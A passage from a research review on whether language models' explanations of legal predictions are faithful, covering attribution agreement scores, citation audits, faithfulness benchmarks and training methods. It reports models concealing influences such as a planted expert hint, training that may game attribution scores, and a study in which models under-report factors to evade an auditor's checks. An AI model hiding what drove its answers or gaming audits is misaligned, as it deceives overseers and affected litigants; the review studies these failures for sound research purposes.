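Sadhu and colleagues also looked inside the models to see when each verdict formed. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's internal state partway through a text and converts it into probabilities for the next word. For the Supreme Court and contract tasks, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the end of each sentence. The ECtHR verdicts are longer than one token, so they instead sorted the 200 likeliest next tokens into those that suggest a violation and those that suggest none. A verdict counted only if its score was at least 1.5 times that of the runner-up. The model's commitment step is then:

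t* = the smallest i for which ℓ<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i+1</sub> = … = ℓ<sub>n</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the verdict decoded at the end of sentence i, and n is the last sentence. If the readings for six sentences are "unclear", "no violation", "violation", "no violation", "violation" and "violation", the commitment step is sentence 5.

The method found no model that committed to a verdict before first naming the authority, but according to the paper, it may have been unable to detect an earlier commitment. The models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first reading came only at a sentence boundary. The result therefore does not establish that the authority guided the decision, or that the models differed from those in which probes found early commitment on general-knowledge questions.

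The researchers then checked whether the reasoning named the authority again once the model had committed. In the main ECtHR comparison, it did so in 20.0% to 70.0% of cases, depending on the model, and this rate did not track how often the verdict responded to the swap. Llama 3.1 8B had the most responsive verdicts (58.6%) but named the authority again in only 33.3% of cases. Qwen3-14B had less responsive verdicts (31.0%) but named the authority again in 70.0% of cases.

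Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models may work in two phases, first restating the authority as a formality and then deciding mainly from the facts. The evidence for this is thin. Their program searched for the authority's name, so it would miss a paragraph that applied Article 8 in detail but called it "this right". A model that repeats the name after committing may also only be summing up. The commitment step is imprecise for a single case. It moved in 8 of 30 cases for Qwen3-8B when the researchers turned off a correction for the imbalance between their two word lists. A stronger test would be to alter the model's internal representation of the authority partway through the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. The researchers leave this to future work.

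### Correct answers with the wrong statute

Most of these tests give the model the legal authority, but lawyers often ask questions without supplying it, so the model has to find the right statute itself. Liao's *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (August 2026) audited four models in this situation, using 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination. Each question has a correct answer and a governing provision, which Liao took from two commercial solution manuals and checked against the official database of laws. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and did not ask for citations, but they usually cited statutes anyway.

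A program then scored the answer and the citation separately. These are the results for criminal law, as percentages of responses:

| Model | Right answer, right statute | Right answer, statute wrong or missing | Wrong answer, right statute | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
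| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

For every model except Qwen, most correct answers did not cite the governing statute. In civil law, 32.7% to 63.1% of responses gave the correct answer but cited the wrong statute or none. Missing citations explain only part of this, since 18.0% to 41.0% of responses across both fields gave the correct answer but cited only statutes other than the governing one.

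A model's wrong citations can look convincing. On one civil-law question, Gemma gave the correct answer in all five runs. It cited three articles each time, but they changed from run to run and never included Article 1146, which governs the issue. When Liao asked GPT-4o mini to recite civil provisions, its answers expressed uncertainty about the wording of every one, yet it cited articles in 89.7% of its civil-law responses.

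Liao's strict matching probably overstates the problem, because another provision may also be relevant and a model can learn a rule without learning its number. Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the answer by eliminating the other options. The models are mostly small or dated, so newer ones may do better. Qwen, the best of the four at recalling statutes, also made the fewest citation errors in criminal law.

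As part of the audit, Liao ran a counterfactual test of the citations by adding a sentence to the civil-law prompt saying that a model unsure of the article number could reason without naming one. For three of the models, the share of responses citing an article fell to about 5%, from starting rates of 70.7% to 89.7%, while accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Qwen's citation rate fell from 96.4% to 57.3%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The models therefore seldom needed to write the article number to reach their answer. They may still have used the rule behind it, since most responses without a number referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code".

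## Whether agreement scores can detect unfaithful explanations

Hint tests, CC-SHAP and counterfactual edits can produce different results for the same explanation. To find out which to trust, researchers need to test them on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful and check whether the faithful ones score higher. The few tests of this kind give little reason to trust agreement scores, and most of the alternatives do no better. None of these tests appears to have used court cases.

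### Building pairs with a known answer

Zaman and Srivastava get their known cases by giving models false facts. They might tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A measure's diagnosticity is how often it prefers the faithful explanation:

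diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

A perfect measure would score 1, and the paper treats 0.5 as chance. A legal version could give one copy of the Article 6 model the rule that a first hearing must take place within three years, and another copy the rule that the whole case must end within ten. Both copies should predict a violation, the first because of the four-year wait and the second because of the eleven-year total length. For the first copy, a good measure would rank the explanation that cites the wait above the one that cites the total length.

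The main experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting objects of a given type, and answering multi-step questions. The researchers put the false facts in the prompt and prepared matching explanations in advance. Each cell below lists the figure for Qwen first, then Gemma.

| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
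|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanation | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
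| Inserting a word into the input | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

No measure beat chance significantly in every setting. Paraphrasing, which counts reasoning as faithful if rewording it leaves the answer unchanged, came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight settings and significantly so in five. For post-hoc explanations, CC-SHAP ranged from 0.345 to 0.898, but both extremes came from the analogies task, and it stayed between 0.466 and 0.560 on the other three. A measure with a diagnosticity of 0.55 picks the right explanation 55 times in 100, which is almost useless for judging a single legal opinion.

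### Ties, failed edits and facts outside the map

A score near zero in the table means that the measure rarely distinguishes the two explanations, not that it rates the unfaithful one higher. The formula requires the measure to rate the faithful explanation higher, so a tie counts as a failure, and a yes-or-no measure produces a tie whenever it passes or fails both explanations. A measure that passed each explanation at random half the time would score 0.25, not 0.5. One that passed 5% of explanations at random would score 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05.

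Ties affect the scores greatly. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.008 when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when they recorded how far its probability moved. The word-insertion test could probably only produce ties in this design, because whether the new word flips the answer doesn't depend on which post-hoc explanation comes with it, and neither prepared explanation would mention the word. Counting each tie as half a success would bring an uninformative measure's score back to 0.5.

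The edits sometimes failed. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the analogies. A model given the statement that Paris is not the capital of France may still treat it as the capital, in which case the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are wrong. The best and worst CC-SHAP scores both come from the analogy task, so neither is good evidence of how well CC-SHAP works.

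Another problem affects CC-SHAP in particular. The researchers held the inserted fact fixed and left it out of the scoring, so the attribution maps covered the question but not the sentence that made Rihanna a researcher or a lawyer. The reason that distinguished the two explanations was therefore outside CC-SHAP's map. Changing the model's parameters instead of its prompt did not help much (0.541 for facts and 0.580 for counting with Qwen), but the deciding fact is missing from the question in that case too. These results therefore give more reason to doubt CC-SHAP when an explanation depends on legal rules the model learned in training than when it depends on facts in the case file, which the map does cover.

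It is also unclear whether CC-SHAP works better on larger models, because it was too slow to include in that part of the study. As models got larger, paraphrasing became more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, paraphrasing scored 0.936 on counting and 0.396 on analogies.

### Checking measures against human labels

Another approach is to have people label the explanations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used about 1,300 chains of thought that annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. One standard measure deletes the reasoning steps one at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability, on the theory that faithful reasoning should matter more to the answer. Its AUC was 0.349, well below chance,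 so it tended to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve a problem will still solve it with a step missing, so its answer barely changes. A justification built around a fixed answer may be easier to disrupt. If so, the score measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, which differs from faithfulness.

A wrong answer was a better sign of unfaithfulness (0.696) than any algorithmic measure. Among wrong answers, none of those measures separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning detectably better than chance. GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge the reasoning, scored 0.830 on correct answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones. This is a problem for legal prediction, where nobody knows yet whether the verdict is right and the wrong verdicts most need checking.

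Human labels are a weak standard, however, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot see how a model reached its answer. The annotators may also have been influenced by whether the answer was correct. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on chains that did not mention a hint that had changed the model's answer from wrong to right. The step-deletion measure again did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. But the comparison group consisted of problems the models had solved unaided, where deleting a step should matter least.

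The study did not test CC-SHAP or any other agreement score, but it shows that a measure with a sensible rationale can rank explanations in reverse order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several faithfulness measures, still describes validating them as an open problem.

### The same words, a different step

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that attribution maps can match even when the reasoning differs. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked to name the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, a model correctly answered William Chomsky, but it explained that Carol's husband was Morris Halle, whose father was William Chomsky. Her husband was Noam Chomsky. The answer and explanation could both draw on the same words of the question ("father", "spouse", "Carol", "Chomsky"), so their attribution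 maps could match closely even though the explanation gets the intermediate step wrong.

*NeuroFaith* addresses this by looking for the intermediate step inside the model. A second language model picks out the key concept in the explanation, here "Morris Halle". The researchers then take the original model's internal states as it reads the question, insert them into a separate prompt, and have the original model describe them in words. If the concept appears in at least one description, the explanation counts as faithful. In this example, the descriptions mentioned Noam Chomsky but not Morris Halle, so the explanation failed the test.

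Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, between 48% and 69% of the explanations of correct answers passed. Bhan and colleagues compared their method with others by checking whether the explanations it marked as faithful were better at locating a model's errors. For instance, if a faithful explanation names the wrong husband, giving the model the right name should help it more than it would help a model whose mistake came later. Their method did best in six of nine settings. A gradient-based agreement score was available in six of the nine and beat their method in two. They used only 352 questions and reported no margins of error, so the advantage is tentative.

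The researchers also applied a version of the method to legal text, asking the models to classify contract clauses as amendments, survival, terminations or terms. The explanations cited concepts such as "notice periods" or "duration of surviving terms". For each cited concept, the researchers found the direction in the model's activations that marked its presence, gradually removed it, and checked whether the probability of the label changed. When the label was right, 53% to 59% of the concepts cited by the three Gemma models passed this test on average, compared with 95% for Mistral-7B.

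These figures need some care because the printed formula counts a concept as important if removing it makes the label *more* likely, which is the reverse of what the test needs. This may only be a notation error. Also, the significance test checks whether the probability changes steadily as the researchers remove the concept, so a tiny effect can pass.

Decoding also requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models. A concept may be present in a form that the decoder misses, or at a point where the researchers did not look. The score also covers only what the explanation mentions. If the Article 6 model cites the four-year wait, and the wait did matter, the explanation gets a full score even if the NGO's name mattered more. Comparing the cited facts with an attribution map would catch that omission, so the two methods are better used together.

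### Predicting what the model will do next

Explanations can also be judged by their use. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, and it allows a direct comparison between written reasons and attribution maps. In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. A reader then had to predict its answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer:

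gain = correct predictions with the explanation − correct predictions without it

The "reader" was another language model, GPT-5 mini, so it remains open whether people would benefit in the same way. To put the maps into words, the researchers used fixed templates such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the gains over 1,204 pairs of questions, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

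| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Chains of thought helped most, but stating the highest-scoring sentence helped much more than the reasons a model wrote after answering. If a legal model gives its verdict before its reasons, a sentence-level attribution map may therefore be a better guide than those reasons to how it will treat the next case.

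Much of the gain from chains of thought, however, came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The follow-up question asked when that office was founded, so the reader could easily guess that the model would decline to answer.

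An explanation can also help predict a model's verdicts and still be unfaithful. Suppose the NGO takes only cases with long delays, and the Article 6 model reacts to the NGO's name while citing the delays. A lawyer who believed the explanation would predict most of the model's verdicts correctly and be wrong only when a different organisation brought a case with a long delay.

### Ruling out effects that any input would produce

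*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for judging whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the information that produced the answer or is made up from the answer alone. The standard pairs every favourable result with a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the supposed cause, and counts only the excess over the control as evidence.

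Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause, a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh next looked for signs that the expert's opinion had still influenced the explanations internally.

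Several signs looked less promising once they were compared with controls. For example, copying internal states from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the model's next-word probabilities, but almost none of the shift depended on what the expert had said. The shift was 0.194 on the paper's scale, and it was still 0.189 when the states came from a run in which the expert had named a different option.

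In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations encoded the expert's choice almost perfectly, and removing it had a small but reliable effect on the explanation. The effect was larger than that of removing a random direction of similar geometry, a common control. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, over the 50% limit Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

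A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the control on one of the two interventions, but the edit based on real labels was about three times as large as the one based on scrambled labels, which could account for the difference. A failed control does not show that the explanation ignored the cause, since the influence may have taken a route the experiment did not test, so in Eftekharizadeh's terms the claim is only "not established".

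The contract-clause test in *NeuroFaith* would be more convincing with a control of this kind, because removing any direction from a model's activations might change its answer somewhat. CC-SHAP also needs a control, because an explanation that drew equally on all six facts of the Article 6 case outscored the model's real one. A suitable control would keep the case and the verdict but replace the explanation with one based on other facts. If the score hardly drops, the score reflects what any explanation of that case would share with the answer.

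### What high and low agreement can mean

Even a reliable agreement score would need interpreting. The table lists the main possible interpretations for the Article 6 case, with a check that could help tell them apart.

| Agreement | Possible meaning | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High | The stated reasons did drive the verdict. | Change a cited fact and see whether the verdict's probability and the reasons change with it. |
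| High | The model used the same facts in a different way, such as linking the year 2008 with violations instead of calculating the delay. | Move both dates back ten years, which keeps the delay the same. |
| High | The NGO's name shaped the explanation, but the text never mentions it. | List the facts that the text cites. |
| High | Most explanations of this case would match the answer's map. | Score an explanation that argues from other facts. |
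| Low | The reasons omit something that drove the verdict, or cite something that did not. | Remove the uncited fact, then the cited one, and have the model reason afresh each time. |
| Low | The explanation is thorough and discusses facts that count against the verdict, such as the adjournments. | Score supporting and opposing facts separately. |
| Low | The case text states the same fact twice, and the explanation cites the mention with the lower score. | Score both mentions as one unit. |
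| Low | The explanation relies on a legal rule that is not in the case text. | Put the rule in the prompt, then change it. |
| Low | The attribution map is wrong. | Repeat the comparison with another attribution method. |

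## Training models so that reasoning and attribution agree

Suppose an audit finds that the NGO's name made the Article 6 model more likely to predict a violation, but the model's reasoning never mentions it. Engineers could retrain the model to disclose the name's influence, to base its verdict more on the reasons it writes, or to stop relying on the name. Any of these might bring the reasoning and the attribution map closer together, but the resulting models would be very different. Disclosure alone would leave the name's influence on the verdict in place, and even a model that ignored the name may misdescribe how it used the dates.

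Researchers have tried most of the methods below only on general material such as tweets, quiz questions and maths problems. The two main studies on court cases date from 2022 and used small models.

### Teaching the model to report what mattered

Training a model to explain itself faithfully requires examples of faithful explanations, and people cannot write these because they cannot see how the model decided. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, calculated the examples instead. They used occlusion to find the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's prediction, then trained the model to give that word when asked which was the most important. An explanation passes their test if blanking out the word it names changes the prediction.

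They used two versions of Tulu-2, an open model built on Llama 2. These are the shares of explanations that passed before and after training:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.255 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.177 → 0.299 |
| Topic of news stories | 0.248 → 0.199 | 0.185 → 0.281 |

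The smaller model's score on news stories fell, but the other five scores rose. Training the models on the correct sentiment labels instead left their sentiment scores almost unchanged, at 0.126 and 0.141, so the sentiment gains came from learning to explain.

The scores after training still look low, partly because most predictions don't change when any one word is blanked out. On the sentiment task, even the calculated explanations passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Those are roughly the highest possible scores, because with only two labels, if blanking out some single word flips the answer, blanking out the most influential word will too.

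Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After training on tweets, the larger model's score rose by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on news stories. Training also raised its score on tweets from 0.234 to 0.435 when it could name any number of words. Doi and colleagues trained other copies to blank out the important word or to rewrite the text so that the prediction would change, but those skills did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

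Naming a single word is a poor template for a legal explanation. In the Article 6 case, the calculated explanation would be F2, the four-year wait, because deleting it lowers the probability of a violation most. Training would therefore teach the model to cite the wait and omit the NGO, although the NGO's effect is more than two-thirds as large. The explanation would also fail the test, since the model still predicts a violation without F2.

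In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to disclose outside influences on their answers. Each answer ends with a line that names the information the model relied on, such as a user's suggestion, or reads "none". To determine the correct line, they removed the suggestion and sampled four more answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if at most one of the four matched it and as not influential if three or four did, and they discarded cases with exactly two matches. They then trained the model on its own responses, correcting only the last line.

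They measured the result by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 and the scores of three other open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. Eleven leading models without this training scored at most 0.66 on a larger set of questions. GPT-5.5, for example, credited 55% of the suggestions that had influenced it, but also 23% of those that had not.

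A simple rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, explains much of this success. The rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. Answers that agree with the suggestion provide better evidence, because the rule does no better than chance on them. On these answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. Training it on the same kind of closing lines, randomly reassigned between examples, left its overall score at 0.50, so it did not improve merely by learning the format.

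Training a model to acknowledge influences in its chain of thought did not help people reading its final answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in its reasoning but still only 0.50 in its final answer. Training the final line, where the model discloses its influences, made the disclosure more accurate, but the reasoning above it did not always support it. Among responses whose reasoning contained a draft of that line, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

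Disclosure also depended on the range of training examples. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at disclosing the influence of software tools (0.72 to 0.53). Training on four kinds of information improved disclosure of some new kinds, such as a user's claimed expertise (0.68 to 0.79), but barely changed disclosure of notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model (0.62 to 0.63). A law firm that trains its model to disclose the influence of a senior lawyer's opinion therefore cannot assume that the model will also disclose the influence of the firm's standing instructions.

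The method also misses influences that change an answer's probability but usually not the answer itself. The Article 6 model predicts a violation 77.5% of the time without the NGO, so at least three of four new answers would be "violation" about 78% of the time. Training would then usually teach the model to write "none". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, and they recommend adding outside audits in high-stakes settings.

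In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and Camburu (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They insert random words or a user's opinion into the input and base the reward on the correlation between whether an insertion affects the model's decision and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. This discourages the model from mentioning every insertion, since a mention counts in its favour only if the insertion affected the decision. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar reward and found that the final answers stayed at chance, but they left out parts of the original method and draw no conclusion about it.

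### Making the verdict depend on the written reasons

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability*, built a two-model system for Chinese criminal cases. The first model reads the facts and writes reasons for the charge and the sentence. The second reads the facts and these reasons, then predicts the statute, the charge and the prison term. The researchers took the example reasons for training from the courts' judgments in a dataset of 89,768 cases.

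To test whether the reasons affected the predictions, the researchers replaced the generated reasons with the court's. The F-score for predicting the charge rose from 95.2 to 99.2, and the share of predicted prison terms within 25% of the correct term rose from 33% to 49%. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the court's reasons can state the charge. In the paper's fraud example, the court wrote that the defendant's behaviour "constituted the crime of fraud".

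The prison terms are better evidence. In the same example, the generated reasons left out the defendant's surrender, and the system predicted 42 months. With the court's reasons, which mentioned the surrender, it predicted 36 months, the actual sentence. A judge could therefore correct the reasons and get a different prediction, as the researchers intend.

The predicted statute did not change, because that part of the system takes only the facts as input. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to treat the written reasons as an explanation of that prediction, however sensible they were. The facts can also affect the charge and the prison term directly, without appearing in the reasons.

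Removing that direct route can reduce accuracy. One version of the system predicted the charge and the prison term from the corresponding reasons alone. Its charge predictions were slightly better than those made from the facts alone, but the share of predicted prison terms within 25% of the actual term fell from 29% to 18%. The generated reasons evidently left out details that matter for sentencing. Even in this version, the reasons might not fully explain the prediction, because an improper fact could still influence which reasons the first model writes.

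A newer approach keeps a single model and rewards it for writing reasoning that affects its answer. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, do this by learning which parts of the reasoning the answer needs. Their method adds an adjustable number to the score behind each attention weight:

attention weights = softmax(attention scores + mask)

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A large negative number in the mask hides a token almost completely, while zero leaves its score unchanged. The researchers train the mask to find the reasoning tokens that are crucial to the correct answer. The model then receives one reward for reasoning that influences the answer and another for getting the answer right.

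They tested the method on school maths and general-knowledge questions with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They report that it can identify influential reasoning tokens and help train models with more transparent reasoning.

But reasoning can influence an answer without explaining it. The Article 6 model could write "this is plainly a violation" just before its verdict. That sentence might strongly affect the verdict, and so earn a high reward, without giving any reason for it. The NGO's name could also lead the model to write more about the delays. That text would then influence the verdict, as the reward requires, but a reader would not learn that the NGO's name had an effect.

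*GRAIL* (2026) uses a related signal for a different purpose. Reinforcement learning usually gives every token of a response the same credit for a correct answer. *GRAIL* uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each token, and gives more credit to the tokens with the highest sensitivity. This helps training reinforce the steps that mattered, but it does not reward the model for making its answer depend more on its reasoning.

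### Changing which facts the model relies on

If a court should ignore an applicant's nationality, a model that relies on it is a bad model even if it discloses doing so. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to remove improper influences like this from models based on LEGAL-BERT.

Paragraph numbers were one influence on the model's predictions. In the 2019 ECtHR dataset, inadmissible cases count as "no violation", and their facts start at lower paragraph numbers because the judgments are laid out differently. A model trained on the original text had an F-score of 81, which fell to 51 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases. A model trained without the numbers scored 83, so good predictions didn't require them, but the original model depended on them.

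To find other misleading cues, the researchers trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from words and short phrases. A legal expert then labeled the most predictive ones as legally relevant or irrelevant. One irrelevant word was "represented", which appears in a standard sentence at the start of almost all inadmissible cases. Adding it to the facts of a case with a violation reversed the models' predictions.

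The researchers then used adversarial training, which pits parts of a system against each other. Small side classifiers try to work out the country, the length of the text and the irrelevant words from the main model's internal representation of a case. The main model learns to predict the outcome while making those classifiers fail:

minimise: error on the outcome − λ × (errors of the side classifiers)

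The parameter λ sets how much weight the model puts on hiding irrelevant information. Having an expert check a list of words takes much less work than having experts mark the relevant passages in thousands of cases.

To see whether the models now focused on the right facts, Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the paragraphs of each case. If an expert had marked ten paragraphs as relevant, they counted how many of those were in the model's top ten. For predicting which articles the Court found violated, the share was 40% for the ordinary model, 46% after removal of all the cues, and 37% for a random ranking. Removing the cues barely changed the model's F-score, averaged over the articles (58.8 before and 58.1 after).

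The gain was small, and the overlap stayed below 50% on every task. Santosh and colleagues suspect the model had partly switched to other irrelevant cues they had not found. An inaccurate attribution map may also help explain the low overlap, since Namazov and colleagues later found integrated gradients little better than random at selecting passages from ECtHR cases. However, Santosh and colleagues never rewarded the model for matching the expert's paragraphs, so it had no chance to learn to pass that test.

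Other researchers do reward the match directly, though with images instead of court cases. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, train models that answer questions about pictures. According to *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), which re-implemented the method, the map traces influence from the answer back through the written reasoning to parts of the image. The reward is the share of the map that falls inside a marked region:

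reward = positive scores inside the marked region ÷ all positive scores

In a legal version, an expert would mark the relevant facts instead. If the expert marked F1 to F4 in the Article 6 case, the model's reward would be 0.25 ÷ 0.475, or about 53%, because the NGO and the region account for nearly half of the positive influence. Training could raise the reward by making the verdict depend less on the NGO, or by changing the model so that the map no longer shows the NGO's influence.

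Changing the facts and rerunning the model can distinguish these two outcomes, but only if the edits differ from those used in training. In *PROSE*, for example, training on paired criminal cases produced a model that did almost perfectly on new pairs but worse than before on cases with weakened evidence.

### When the score becomes the target

The studies discussed so far reward disclosure, influence on the answer or attention to relevant material. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* instead rewards agreement, by training small Llama 3 models to write explanations whose attribution maps resemble those of their answers. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers sampled five explanations and ranked them by how closely their maps matched the answer's. They then paired the best match, as the preferred explanation, with the worst, as the rejected one, and trained the models on these pairs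 using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one text over another.

On common-sense questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206 when the maps came from LIME. Accuracy changed little, and three graduate students found the explanations about as plausible as before. Training the model only to imitate the best-matching explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107. The paper concludes that training has to include bad explanations as well as good ones. Training on one set of questions also improved agreement on others, by about 10% to 14% relative to the original scores.

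In some cases, the improvement probably depended on changes in how the model answered, as well as how it explained. When the retrained 3-billion-parameter model explained answers given by the original, agreement measured with LIME hardly rose, from 0.225 to 0.227. It reached 0.247 only when the retrained model gave both the answer and the explanation. A firm therefore could not expect the same benefit from adding the retrained model to its existing system only as an explainer. The gains were negligible for a Qwen model, whose median score fell slightly.

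More worryingly, the gains did not carry over between attribution methods. Models trained to improve agreement as measured by integrated gradients showed no consistent improvement when agreement was measured by LIME. On common-sense questions, for example, the larger model's LIME score stayed at 0.177 after training on the same kind of question. The paper's explanation is that the two methods measure different kinds of importance. Another possibility is that each model learned the quirks of the method that produced its reward.

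The paper rejects this second explanation because cosine similarity also improved, by up to 93%, although training used only rank correlation. But both measures compare the same attribution maps. If the maps are wrong in a consistent way, a model that learns to match the maps' errors could improve on both measures. The 93% increase was also from a very low base, from about 0.011 to 0.021. It would be more convincing to show that changing the inputs cited in the new explanations affects the answers more than before.

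Training on a faulty map can make explanations worse while their scores improve. If researchers calculate the Article 6 map without letting the model rewrite its reasoning, the NGO's score could be 0.02 instead of 0.125, as described earlier. Training would then discourage the model from mentioning the NGO prominently, because such an explanation would match the map poorly. Even with a correct map, rewarding cosine similarity could teach the model to spread its explanation evenly over the facts, since an explanation that drew equally on all six scored 0.75 and the model's own scored 0.73.

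Deciding which explanations to check creates another incentive problem. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor can test only some of these reports. To test one, the auditor replaces that part of the input several times and counts how often the answer changes. If the auditor concentrates on the parts that the model reports as important, which seems sensible, a part that it reports as unimportant goes unchecked.

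For each part of the input, the expected penalty is:

expected penalty = chance of a check × [ (reported influence − true influence)² + noise ]

noise = true influence × (1 − true influence) ÷ number of tests

Suppose that replacing the NGO changes the verdict in a borderline case half the time, that no other fact matters, and that each check consists of three tests. If the model truthfully reports an influence of 0.5, it loses an average of 0.083 per check because three tests give only a rough estimate. If it reports zero, the auditor never checks the NGO and the model loses nothing. If the auditor checked the NGO regardless of the report, the model would lose an average of 0.333 per check by reporting zero, so it would do better to report truthfully.

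In a simulation based on general question-answering tasks, an agent that maximised its score reported zero for 36.9% of the factors. Adding a bonus for each reported factor made it exaggerate factors that had no effect. When the auditor instead reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

Zhang and colleagues showed five commercial models the expected reward for each possible report, and the models overwhelmingly chose the policy with the highest expected reward. Without this information, the models adapted much less. Reinforcement learning might still produce the same behaviour, since it favours high-scoring responses whether or not the model can work out the incentive, but Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on these rewards.

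The share of checks an auditor needs to reserve depends on the noise. In the NGO example, with six facts, 10% would not be enough. By the paper's formulas, the auditor would have to reserve more than two-thirds of the checks for honesty to be a better strategy than silence. With 100 tests per check instead of three, about 6% would be enough.

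## What an explanation must show to be of use in law

Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what people will do with it. Someone who loses a case because of a model's prediction needs to know what to challenge. A judge who asks a model for a draft opinion may only need sound arguments. European law deals mainly with the first situation, and since 2025 it has come fairly close to requiring faithfulness, at least for decisions made without human involvement.

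### The right to an explanation under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

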